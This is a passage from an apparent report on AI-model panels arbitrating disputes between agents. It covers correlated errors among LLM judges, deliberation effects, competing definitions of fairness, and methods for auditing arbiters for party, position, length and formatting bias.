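A panel of three might do badly just because of which models happen to be on it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

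Kohli defines effective votes with the formula above. The calculation scores each judge on 1,000 items, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It then averages the correlations between the scores for all 36 pairs of judges, which gives 0.391. With nine judges, that gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. A second method, which doesn't assume that all pairs are about equally correlated, gave 2.16.

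For comparison, Kohli also simulated judges who had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. The simulation accounted for how much people had disagreed about each item. The other tasks were judging a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), choosing the better explanation of a situation (AlphaNLI) and choosing the better of two AI answers (RewardBench).

| Task | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
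|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

An operator can't know which judge is best until the answers are marked, so they would have to choose one in advance based on its record in settled cases. Even so, the panel of nine was never meaningfully better than one good judge. On the main task, five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, and the other four added 0.22. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

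Ambiguity in these items can't explain most of the overlap. The most common human answer is not always a clear majority, and a model that gives another reasonable answer counts as wrong. But Kohli looked separately at 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

None of the four tasks involved evidence from two hostile parties. RewardBench comes closest to arbitration, because the judge has to choose between two answers, and it had the fewest effective votes. All nine judges also favoured whichever answer appeared first, so arbiters need a separate test for this bias.

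### When arbiters discuss the case

Deliberation is meant to let a well-informed minority correct the majority. Kota cites an experiment by Yilun Du and colleagues in which three models' accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from about 70% to 95% after they debated the answers. Arithmetic suits debate because any participant can check each step of a calculation, so a model that has made a mistake can see where it went wrong.

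Evidence in a dispute is harder to check, and a confident error can spread. Suppose a sofa arrived torn, and the carrier's photograph shows an undamaged box. One arbiter gives a 95% probability that the tear happened after delivery, taking the photograph as proof that the sofa arrived intact. Another notes that the photograph may have been taken at the depot, and gives a 60% probability that the seller is liable. In the second round, each arbiter reads the other's reasons. Neither can find out where the photograph was taken, so the less confident arbiter adopts the other's answer. The final vote is unanimous and doesn't reflect the only useful doubt.

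In the deliberation experiment, each model first answered independently, then read the other two models' anonymous answers and reasoning and could change its mind. GPT-5 nano, whose errors overlapped least with the others', changed 26 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 16 wrong ones. Kota blames the fall to 76% on models persuading each other to accept wrong answers, which the paper calls "persuasive error propagation".

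The mechanism is plausible, but it can't explain most of the fall in accuracy. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed between the rounds, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Undoing these changes shows that the models were right on about 75% to 76% of questions before they read one another's reasoning. The same three models scored 81% to 82% when they worked alone, although the first round was supposed to follow the same procedure. Some unexplained difference between the two runs probably caused most of the fall. The experiment gives no good reason to add deliberation, but it doesn't show that deliberation itself lowers accuracy by seven percentage points.

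It does show that agreement reached after a discussion is only weak evidence that an answer is right. On 58 questions, the models disagreed at first and agreed after reading one another's reasoning. They were right on 56.9% of these, compared with 52.7% of the 129 questions on which they never agreed. An operator should therefore keep the first, independent votes, even if the arbiters later discuss the case.

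Requiring unanimity would make this problem worse, because if every ruling has to be unanimous, unanimity can't help anyone tell a sound ruling from a doubtful one. *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2025) proposes a blockchain on which models deliberate until they all agree, and lists false statements by models, bias and malicious prompts among the remaining risks.

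### Agreement as a warning system

The independent votes in Kota's experiment did little to improve accuracy, but they were a good indicator of which answers to distrust. This table divides the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
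| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

The panel gave unanimous, confident answers to 563 questions (47%), and only 12 of those answers were wrong. An operator could let the panel decide such cases and send the others to a person. Confident answers were more reliable than hesitant ones only when the models agreed.

The 97.87% figure is probably too optimistic for arbitration. Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions that were used to measure its success, so new questions could give a lower figure. Most of the questions were also about ordinary matters such as sport, politics and entertainment. The models are likely to disagree on more of the questions in disputes, so a smaller share would qualify for automatic rulings. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58.0% of questions about companies, which may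 be closer to a commercial dispute.

A unanimous ruling can be wrong even when the panel is large. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent judges, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. A party that loses nine votes to none may reasonably but wrongly think the matter is beyond doubt.

Kota also didn't test whether a single model's confidence would have sorted the questions as well as the panel did. If so, an operator could get much of the benefit for about a third of the price.

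### What might make arbiters more independent

Kohli found that choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

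Other simple changes failed too. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the possible answers or adding randomness left the main result between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Better ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. A method that gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another.

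jmlago suggests giving validators different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer, an investigative journalist and a financial auditor. Kohli didn't test roles of this kind and accepts that they could change the correlation. But a role changes only the instructions, and the model behind it has the same training and the same gaps in its knowledge.

Giving the arbiters different evidence looks more promising for mistakes like the one about Glen Powell, because one of them might have found the announcement by searching separately. Kota deliberately gave all three models the same sources to compare their reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much separate searches would help. Separate searches can also be unfair, because a party can't answer evidence that only one arbiter has seen. A reasonable procedure would be for the arbiters to search separately, show both parties everything they find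 and then vote based on all the evidence. They would miss fewer facts this way, but they could still all misread the same document.

Different tools could help arbiters with specific questions. For example, Kota proposes sending questions about cryptocurrency prices to a price database instead of a general web search. This should make the arbiters' answers more accurate but not more independent, since a mistake in the database would mislead all of them. An operator could have two arbiters use separate databases and involve a person whenever their answers differ.

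Training arbiters differently is the most direct approach and the least tested. Kota suggests adding a fourth model trained towards a different objective. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would give a panel of nine about 3.5 effective votes and close roughly half of the accuracy gap. It is not yet known whether unusual model designs or specialist training can lower the correlation that far.

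Adding people to the panel is another option. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. However, the comparison is biased in people's favor because the most common human answer was defined as correct, so any mistake that most people made was counted as a correct answer.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap just as much. In Kohli's tests, the number of effective votes stayed close to two whether the panel was right 69% or 93% of the time, though accuracy varied because of the tasks and prompts, not because the models were better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the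 larger, more accurate ones had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

An operator can measure the overlap on its own panel using settled cases whose correct outcomes it trusts. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 items. The operator records which arbiters were wrong on which cases, averages the correlations and applies the formula. Kohli advises caution if the effective votes come to less than half the number of judges. Kota's panel falls below that threshold, with 1.4 effective votes from three models. The operator should repeat the measurement whenever a model on the panel changes, because a vendor's update can change the model's errors.

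## Choosing a definition of fairness that can be checked

An arbiter that decides nine cases out of ten correctly can still be unfair, for example if nearly all its mistakes hurt small sellers. Testing for this requires a definition of fairness precise enough that a record of past rulings could show the arbiter fails to meet it.

### Who is owed fairness

Principals have the clearest claim to fair treatment because they accept the rules, pay the fees and bear the losses. ADRP also treats them as the parties to a dispute.

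Much of the research instead compares how well the agents do. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers typically measure fairness by how evenly the agents share the rewards, according to *FairTest* (2026). But a developer chooses what the reward measures, and the reward may be a poor guide to the principal's interests, as the agents' targets were at the hypothetical retailer.

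Third parties can suffer from a ruling they never agreed to. If two agents settle a conflict over office heating by turning it off, the staff get cold. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, argued that a fair procedure must represent the concerns of the people affected at every stage. The staff will rarely have an agent in the case, so the simplest protection is a limit that no ruling may cross, such as a minimum temperature.

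*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) comes closer to treating fairness as something owed to the agents themselves. It argues for giving every agent equal decision-making power, citing the dignity of taking part and legitimacy, meaning whether decisions seem rightful and acceptable. In commerce, however, the principals have to find a decision acceptable, and one vote per agent would let a firm gain influence by running more agents. Giving each principal one vote works better. The argument from legitimacy leaves open whether an AI system could have interests of its own.

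### Applying the agreed rules correctly

For disagreements over facts, the most direct definition of fairness is that the arbiter applies the agreed rules correctly and makes mistakes equally often for each group of parties. The groups might be small and large sellers, or principals whose agents run on different companies' models. The arbiter can make two kinds of mistake, upholding an invalid claim or rejecting a valid one. If the rates of both are equal across groups, the arbiter has what *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls error rate balance.

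To check it, an auditor needs the class of each party, the ruling and the correct outcome. The correct outcome is hard to obtain, because someone has to decide a sample of cases again with better evidence or more time. The sample should be random, since appealed cases are not typical.

Testing whether an arbiter treats two classes equally requires a fairly large sample. Suppose the arbiter wrongly upholds 10% of invalid claims in each class. With 100 invalid claims from each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to eight percentage points. Reducing that margin to three points requires about 770 invalid claims from each class.

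### Treating like cases alike

Sometimes nobody can establish the correct outcome, but it is still possible to compare one ruling with another. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define fairness as treating similar individuals similarly. They assume a measure of the distance between any two cases, *d*(*x*, *y*), and allow for some randomness in the decisions. If *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities of each outcome in case *x*, and *D* is the difference between two such sets, a fair procedure satisfies

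*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every pair of cases. Suppose two sofas arrive in the wrong shade and the orders differ slightly in price, so the distance between the cases is 0.1. If the arbiter grants a refund in 80% of runs on the first case, it must do so in 70% to 90% of runs on the second. If the only difference is the parties' names, the distance is zero and the probabilities must match exactly, which is the idea behind one common test for bias.

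The check requires pairs of cases, several runs of the arbiter on each, and an agreed measure of distance. Choosing the measure is the hardest part. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which the difference between two applicants' experience is divided by the largest difference in the data. The same method could compare late deliveries, but a single order that arrived a year late would make every other difference tiny. Delays of two and nine days would be only 0.02 apart, so the arbiter would have to treat them almost identically.

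*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that the definition is also limited because it compares only similar individuals. It barely constrains how an arbiter treats two very different cases. It also permits an arbiter that ignores the evidence and tosses a coin every time, because every case then has the same probability of each outcome. Like treatment is therefore useful only alongside a check that the rulings make sense.

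Comparing overall success rates is easier but reveals less. Dwork and her co-authors show that two groups can receive favourable decisions at the same rate while individuals get blatantly unfair results. For instance, an arbiter could uphold half the claims from each of two marketplaces, but choose the valid ones from the first and pick at random from the second.

### Fair procedure

Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), summarises as consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, opportunities to correct mistakes, representation of those affected, and conformity with general moral standards. Much of this overlaps with the definitions above. What procedure adds is a set of steps that an auditor can check without knowing who should have won:

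- **Notice:** when each principal, and not only its agent, learned of the claim and of the part that software would play in deciding it.
- **A hearing:** whether each side saw all the evidence and had time to answer it.
- **An impartial arbiter:** who pays the arbiter, and whether it has a stake in either party.
- **Reasons:** whether the ruling names the rule and the evidence behind it, so that the loser can point to a mistake.

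The law already turns some of these into specific duties. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) covers bodies that settle disputes between consumers and traders out of court. If such a body uses automated means in its decisions, it must inform the parties in advance and let them request a review by a qualified person. The preamble gives the risks of bias and opacity as the reason. Member states must apply the rules from 20 September 2028, but the rules won't cover disputes between two businesses, even if AI agents are involved.

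California's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 1281.92* (2023) offers a simple test of impartiality. It bars an arbitration company from a consumer case if the company has a financial interest in one of the parties, or had one in the past year. An operator of AI arbiters could apply the same test to the companies that supply its models, since a model might otherwise decide a dispute involving its own developer.

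People care about how their case is decided as well as whether they win. MacCoun (2005) describes three decades of research showing that this holds even when the outcome is unfavourable or the process is slow and costly. Tyler found the same among 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or courts, though only 23% of them had been to court. It is less clear how much a principal would care about a hearing over a $20 order that its agent attended on its behalf.

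A record showing that an arbiter followed every procedure doesn't show that its ruling was right. An arbiter can notify both sides, read everything they submit, give reasons and still misunderstand the contract.

### Fair division

In a conflict over a shared resource, fairness concerns who gets how much. A division is proportional if each of *n* parties values its own share at 1/*n* of the whole or more. It is envy-free if no party would rather have someone else's share. To check either, an arbiter needs to know how each party values the shares, including those that went to others. The shares can differ in size. If one delivery firm needs the loading bay in the morning and another in the evening, a division that gives the first firm fewer slots could be both proportional and envy-free.

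Bargaining theory also accounts for each party's fallback, which is what it would have without an agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) identified the fair bargain as the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

Suppose agents A and B work for two firms that share ten hours on a powerful computer. Each hour is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. Without an agreement, A could use another machine worth 2 in total, while B would have nothing. If A receives *x* hours, its share is worth *x* and B's is worth 2(10 − *x*), or 20 − 2*x*.

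| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's gain over fallback | B's gain over fallback | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Nash bargaining | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Equal gains | 7.33 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 12.67 |
| Highest total value | 2 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 18 |

**Equal split** gives each firm 10 ÷ 2 = 5 hours. The arbiter needs no information about values, so neither agent can gain by lying about them. Because the hours are identical, this is the only division that is proportional and envy-free. But it doesn't account for the fallbacks, so if A's other machine were worth 6, A would refuse the five hours.

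**Nash bargaining** maximises (*x* − 2)(20 − 2*x*). This product is zero when A gets 2 or 10 hours and peaks halfway between, at 6. Its main attraction is that the arbiter doesn't have to compare one firm's values with the other's. If B doubled all its figures, the product would double for every division, and A would still get 6 hours. But A can gain by exaggerating its fallback. If it claimed that its other machine was worth 4, it would get 7 hours.

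Nash derived the rule from a few assumptions, including that no other bargain would be better for both parties and that parties in identical positions get the same. The most debatable is that removing options nobody chose shouldn't change the result. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different assumptions and derives a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Here both rules give A 6 hours. If B could use at most 4 hours, Nash's rule would still give A 6, because B was getting only 4 anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would raise A's share to 7.33 hours, because the most B could gain would fall from 16 to 8.

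**Equal gains** sets *x* − 2 equal to 20 − 2*x*, so 3*x* = 22 and *x* = 7.33. Both firms benefit equally from the agreement, which many people would consider the natural meaning of fairness. However, the arbiter has to measure both firms' gains on one scale. Ehud Kalai's 1977 paper on this family of rules (included in the collection *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games*) has "Interpersonal Utility Comparisons" in its title. B can also get more time by understating its needs. If it claimed that an hour was worth only 1, it would get 4 hours instead of 2.67.

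**Highest total value** adds the values of the two shares, *x* + 20 − 2*x* = 20 − *x*. The total grows as A's share shrinks, so A gets only the 2 hours that match its fallback. This would be the obvious choice if one firm owned both agents, but it is hard to defend for separate firms because A gains nothing over its fallback. It also rewards exaggeration, since A would get all ten hours by claiming that each was worth 3.

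If the values are in dollars and the firms can pay each other, both can gain more than they would under Nash bargaining or equal gains without a payment. B takes all ten hours, worth $20, and pays A $11. A is $9 better off than with its other machine, and B keeps $9. Nash showed that his rule gives bargainers equal money profits in this situation, so the two rules give the same result.

Some resources can't be divided, such as a single nine o'clock slot at a loading bay. Nash allowed for bargains in which chance decides who benefits, so a fair coin toss between two firms with no alternative would meet his definition. An auditor would need a record of how the toss was made as well as the result.

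Small changes in a formula can also change which agent looks badly treated. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes a measure that multiplies the agents' expected rewards without subtracting their fallbacks. In this example, that would give A 5 hours instead of 6. *FairTest* uses Jain's index, which is the square of the summed rewards, divided by the product of the number of agents and the sum of the squared rewards. It equals 1 if all rewards are the same and 1/*n* if one of *n* agents takes everything. When the index is applied to the total value of each share, the Nash division scores 0.98 and the equal-gains division slightly less. When it is applied to gains over the fallbacks, the Nash division scores 0.90 and the equal-gains division scores 1. A fairness score therefore means little unless the operator states which quantity it was calculated from.

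### When two definitions collide

An arbiter can fail one reasonable definition of fairness because it satisfies another. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims from each of two marketplaces, and 60% of the claims from the first are valid, compared with 20% from the second. It upholds 90% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones from each marketplace.

| | First marketplace | Second marketplace |
|---|---|---|
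| Valid claims | 600 | 200 |
| Valid claims upheld | 540 | 180 |
| Invalid claims upheld | 40 | 80 |
| All claims upheld | 580 | 260 |
| Share of upheld claims that were valid | 93% | 69% |

The arbiter has the same error rates for both classes, so a claimant with a valid claim has the same chance of winning in either marketplace. But rulings against sellers are much less reliable in the second, where 31% of the sellers who lose did nothing wrong, compared with 7% in the first. Chouldechova calls the requirement that these shares be equal "predictive parity".

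Her paper shows why both can't hold at once. Let *p* be the share of claims that are valid, *v* the share of upheld claims that are valid, and *u* the share of valid claims that the arbiter upholds. The share of invalid claims it upholds must then be

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *u*

If *v* and *u* are the same in both marketplaces but *p* differs, this share must differ too. To raise it to 93% in the second marketplace while still upholding 90% of valid claims, the arbiter could uphold only 1.7% of invalid claims, or about 13 instead of 80. With the same evidence, it could probably do that only by demanding stronger proof from claimants there, and some claimants with valid claims would then lose.

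This problem became public through COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labeled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data Chouldechova examined, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, the tool could not have both equal error rates and an equally reliable label.

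*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give probabilities. It requires that a stated probability mean the same thing in each group, and that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score whichever group they belong to. Both requirements can be met only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of true cases (equal base rates). Meeting them even approximately requires conditions close to one of these. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the AI panel with human judges wouldn't avoid the trade-off.

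Better evidence narrows the gap between the two marketplaces. If the arbiter upheld 99% of valid claims and 1% of invalid ones, 99% of upheld claims would be valid in the first marketplace and 96% in the second. This is another reason to work on acceptance criteria and independent records before debating which definition to adopt.

The base rates may also be wrong. If an operator takes the 20% from the arbiter's own past rulings, and the arbiter was wrongly rejecting claims from that marketplace, its bias will look like a fact about the claimants.

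### Matching the definition to the conflict

When agents compete for a shared resource, the arbiter needs a rule for dividing it. It should apply that rule only to feasible options, much as AURA checks feasibility first. Choosing the division with the highest total value suits agents that belong to one firm. Rival firms should usually pay each other if they can. If they can't, and neither can verify the other's figures, an equal split is the safest choice, even though it ignores their different needs.

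When commands contradict each other, the auditor can check whether the arbiter always followed the declared order of precedence. Following the order consistently doesn't show that it was fair to the people it affects. They need a say in writing it, or at least a limit that protects them.

Error rates suit disagreements over facts, because a correct answer exists and further evidence may reveal it. If the only consequence is a refund, equal error rates are probably enough. If a marketplace also suspends sellers that lose, the reliability of each upheld claim matters too. Because these two requirements conflict, the marketplace should look at more evidence before suspending a seller, rather than base both the refund and the suspension on one ruling.

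A disagreement over performance, such as the one about the sofa's colour, may have no correct answer, so an error rate would depend mostly on whom the auditor asked. A better test of fairness is whether the arbiter treats similar cases alike and gives reasons that a later arbiter can follow.

Every dispute should be handled fairly, but which parts of a fair procedure matter most depends on the dispute. Tyler found that people's idea of a fair procedure varied with the situation, not with who they were. His paper also describes how consistency can conflict with accuracy in criminal sentencing, since a judge can fit a punishment to the individual only if the law permits different sentences for the same crime. An AI arbiter that must follow its past rulings faces a similar problem when a new case has an unusual feature.

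### Who should choose, and what to publish

The parties should choose the definition before any dispute arises, while neither knows which side of a case it will be on. If they wait, each will prefer whichever measure supports its own case, as the two sides in the COMPAS argument did. The arbiter's vendor should not choose alone, because it could pick the test its product already passes.

Prior agreement is weak protection if one side writes the terms and the other clicks to accept them. Resnik, Garlock and Wang (2020) describe the advantages companies gain from drafting arbitration clauses and using them repeatedly, as well as efforts to limit what the public can learn about the cases. In such markets, a regulator or another outside body should set at least a minimum standard. Dwork and colleagues likewise suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply their measure of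 similarity, which they want to be public and open to revision. An outside body could also speak for third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

Operators can model what they publish on a California law. *Code of Civil Procedure Section 1281.96* (2015), since amended, required arbitration companies to publish, at least quarterly, data on each consumer case from the past five years. The data included who won, the amounts claimed and received, how often the business had been in arbitration before, the key dates, and the arbitrator's name and fee. JAMS, a large arbitration company, still publishes a quarterly spreadsheet under this law. Case-by-case data are more useful than a single fairness score because outsiders can use them to apply a definition of fairness that the operator didn't choose.

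Win rates alone could mislead them, though. In the example above, claimants from the first marketplace win 58% of their cases and those from the second win 26%, even though the arbiter's error rates are identical. An operator should therefore also publish:

- the definition it uses, who chose it and when
- the size of the gap between groups that would count as a failure
- error rates from a random sample that people decided again, with the number of cases in each group
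- the measure of similarity or the division formula, including how it treats fallbacks
- the model versions and instructions behind each ruling

Some of these details could identify a small firm or reveal what it was willing to pay. The operator can give an independent auditor the full record and publish less, but it should say what it has withheld.

### The objection that fairness resists measurement

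Some would reject the idea of a checkable definition of fairness. Chouldechova herself writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that a tool can satisfy a fairness criterion and still do unequal harm, depending on how people use it. *Fair Agents* (2026) adds that fairness depends on context and changes over time, which is hard to capture with tests on stored data. Publishing a number can also lead operators to target the number itself. An operator might close the gap in error rates by making more mistakes against the group it used to treat well.

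These are good reasons not to treat a score as proof of fairness, but a score can still reveal a failure. If, in a large enough sample, an arbiter rejects 10% of valid claims from large sellers and 30% from small ones, the operator needs to explain the difference, whatever its view of justice. Publishing both groups' error rates, and not only the gap between them, would also expose an operator that equalised the rates by raising the lower one.

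If fairness has no explicit measure, a vendor can claim that its arbiter is fair whatever the arbiter does. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2026), a review, reports that conceptual work in that field often discusses fairness as a goal without defining such a measure.

People's sense of fair treatment can also be measured. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, by Tyler and a co-author, reports that researchers have robust tools for measuring whether people feel they had a voice and were treated neutrally and with respect. Operators could survey principals after a ruling, including those who lost. But a polite explanation can leave a party satisfied with a biased ruling, so survey results should supplement the error rates, not replace them. When the two conflict, a person should read some of the cases.

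## Testing an arbiter for bias

A record of past rulings may show that small sellers lose more often than large ones, but it can't show why. Small sellers may file weaker claims or keep poorer records. An auditor can investigate by giving the arbiter prepared cases and changing one feature at a time:

1. Build a set of cases with known answers.
2. Give the arbiter each case again with the parties' identities exchanged and the facts unchanged. This is a party-swap test.
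3. Change the order, length and style of the submissions, the AI provider behind each agent and the size of each principal, one at a time.
4. Run every version more than once.
5. Compare the arbiter's error rates across groups of parties.
6. Publish the method and the results, with their uncertainty.

### Building and swapping the cases

Known answers can come from settled cases that people have decided again with better evidence, or from invented cases in which the agreed terms allow only one result. But a bias may not show up in a test set that contains only clear cases. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, with the answer choices in their original order and then shuffled. The results showed no sign of bias, as shuffling turned three right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones.

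The order of the options mattered far more on questions of preference. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the two options changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5. A dispute over the colour of a sofa is more like these questions than like an exam, so the test set needs many cases with evenly balanced evidence.

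*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 200 pairs of answers that deserved a tie, such as the same content with and without formatting. A judge that tends to favor one kind of answer in these pairs is biased, and nobody has to decide which answer should have won to show it. An auditor could test an arbiter the same way, using two equally good claims to one loading bay.

When swapping the parties, the auditor has to change every trace of identity, including those in invoices, addresses and email signatures, while keeping the facts plausible. For example, a corner shop could not plausibly have shipped 40,000 sofas in a week. If the auditor swaps the names and also reverses the order in which the parties appear, the large company stays first in both versions, and a preference for whichever party comes first will look like a preference for large companies. Testing four versions of each case,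 with the original and swapped names each presented in both orders, avoids this.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor compares claims from large companies with different claims from small ones and wants to tell a 50% win rate from a 55% one. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and it should detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time (80% power). These two requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of cases in each group is

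*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That makes 3,120 cases in total. A gap half as large would take about four times as many.

A party-swap test needs fewer because the same case appears under both names, so differences in merit cancel out. Here is an invented result for 320 claims, each decided once with a large company as the claimant and once with a small one:

| | Upheld for the small company | Rejected for the small company |
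|---|---|---|
| Upheld for the large company | 152 | 24 |
| Rejected for the large company | 8 | 136 |

The arbiter upheld 176 of the 320 claims (55%) under the large company's name and 160 (50%) under the small one's. Only the 32 claims whose rulings changed with the name are evidence of whether names mattered, and 24 of those changes favoured the large company. If names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to favour either company, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the test had instead used 320 different claims for each company, with the same win rates, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

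If *d* is the share of rulings that change and *g* is the gap in win rates, the number of cases is

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *g*²))² ÷ *g*²

Detecting a five-point gap takes about 310 cases if 10% of rulings change and about 630 if 20% do. If half change, as they would if the arbiter decided each ruling by coin toss, it takes nearly 1,570, and pairing no longer has an advantage.

Some rulings change for reasons unconnected with the parties, and an auditor can measure how often by running the unchanged case again. If 8% of rulings change on a repeat and 10% after a swap, most of the changes after the swap are noise, and whether they favor one party matters more than how many there are. Repeats make the result for each case steadier, but ten runs of one case don't count as ten cases, because they share its peculiarities.

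Testing many features also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs five independent tests at the 5% level, an unbiased arbiter has about a 23% chance of failing at least one. Using a 1% level for each test brings that chance back to about 5%, but the auditor then needs roughly 50% more cases to detect the same bias.

### Preference for the first or last submission

Position bias is hard to predict, but it is easy to test for by showing an arbiter the same two answers in both orders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran this test on models from four open-weight families, collecting 9,312 judgments. The first answer won 77.8% of the time, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. Random error can't explain a rate above 50%, since a judge choosing at random would change the winner in only about half the pairs.

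The same model can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 329 of its verdicts depended on the order of the summaries, and 273 of those favoured the second. On the same task, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts, of which 794 favoured the second summary and one favoured the first. An operator therefore has to test its model on the kind of case the model will arbitrate, rather than rely on a published figure.

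Some strong models show almost no overall preference for the first or second answer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Moving to a cheaper model from the same company can therefore introduce bias. Even when the overall difference is small, many rulings may change when the answers are swapped, with the changes in each direction cancelling out. An audit should therefore report how many rulings change as well as which side gains.

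The usual remedy is to decide each case twice, swapping the order of the two sides, and accept the ruling only if it is the same both times. In Soumik's experiment, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 percentage points and doubled the cost. Soumik counts cases with conflicting rulings as ties, but a tie doesn't determine what happens to money in escrow. An operator could send those cases to a person.

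### Length and formatting

Soumik tested for length bias by padding answers to nearly three times their original size. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often (−0.12).

Formatting had a larger effect on most of the judges. Four of the five scored between +0.40 and +0.76 in favour of a formatted answer over the same content in plain prose, while GPT-4o scored only +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

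*Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict, for example 0.003 for Claude Opus 4.6. A correlation across ordinary answers can still miss a bias if the longer answer is better on some questions and worse on others. Padding an answer isolates the effect of length because the substance stays the same.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is longer minus its accuracy when the right answer is shorter. An auditor can use the same measure on an arbiter for cases with known answers. An arbiter that is right in 90% of cases where the deserving party wrote more, and 80% of cases where that party wrote less, has a length bias of ten percentage points.

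These biases are fairly easy to reduce. The operator can set a length limit and convert both submissions to plain text in the same template, as long as the conversion preserves tables that serve as evidence.

The audit should use the same instructions as live cases. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers with and without a list of criteria. The rankings with and without the list agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time. If rulings between two parties were equally sensitive to the criteria, removing the list would change about one ruling in twelve.

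### AI-written text and the arbiter's own model

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis et al., 2025) tested whether models favour text written by AI. Five models chose between descriptions of what appeared to be two products, two research papers or two films. Both descriptions were of the same item, but a person wrote one and a model wrote the other. Each pair appeared in both orders. The table shows how often the models chose GPT-4's description.

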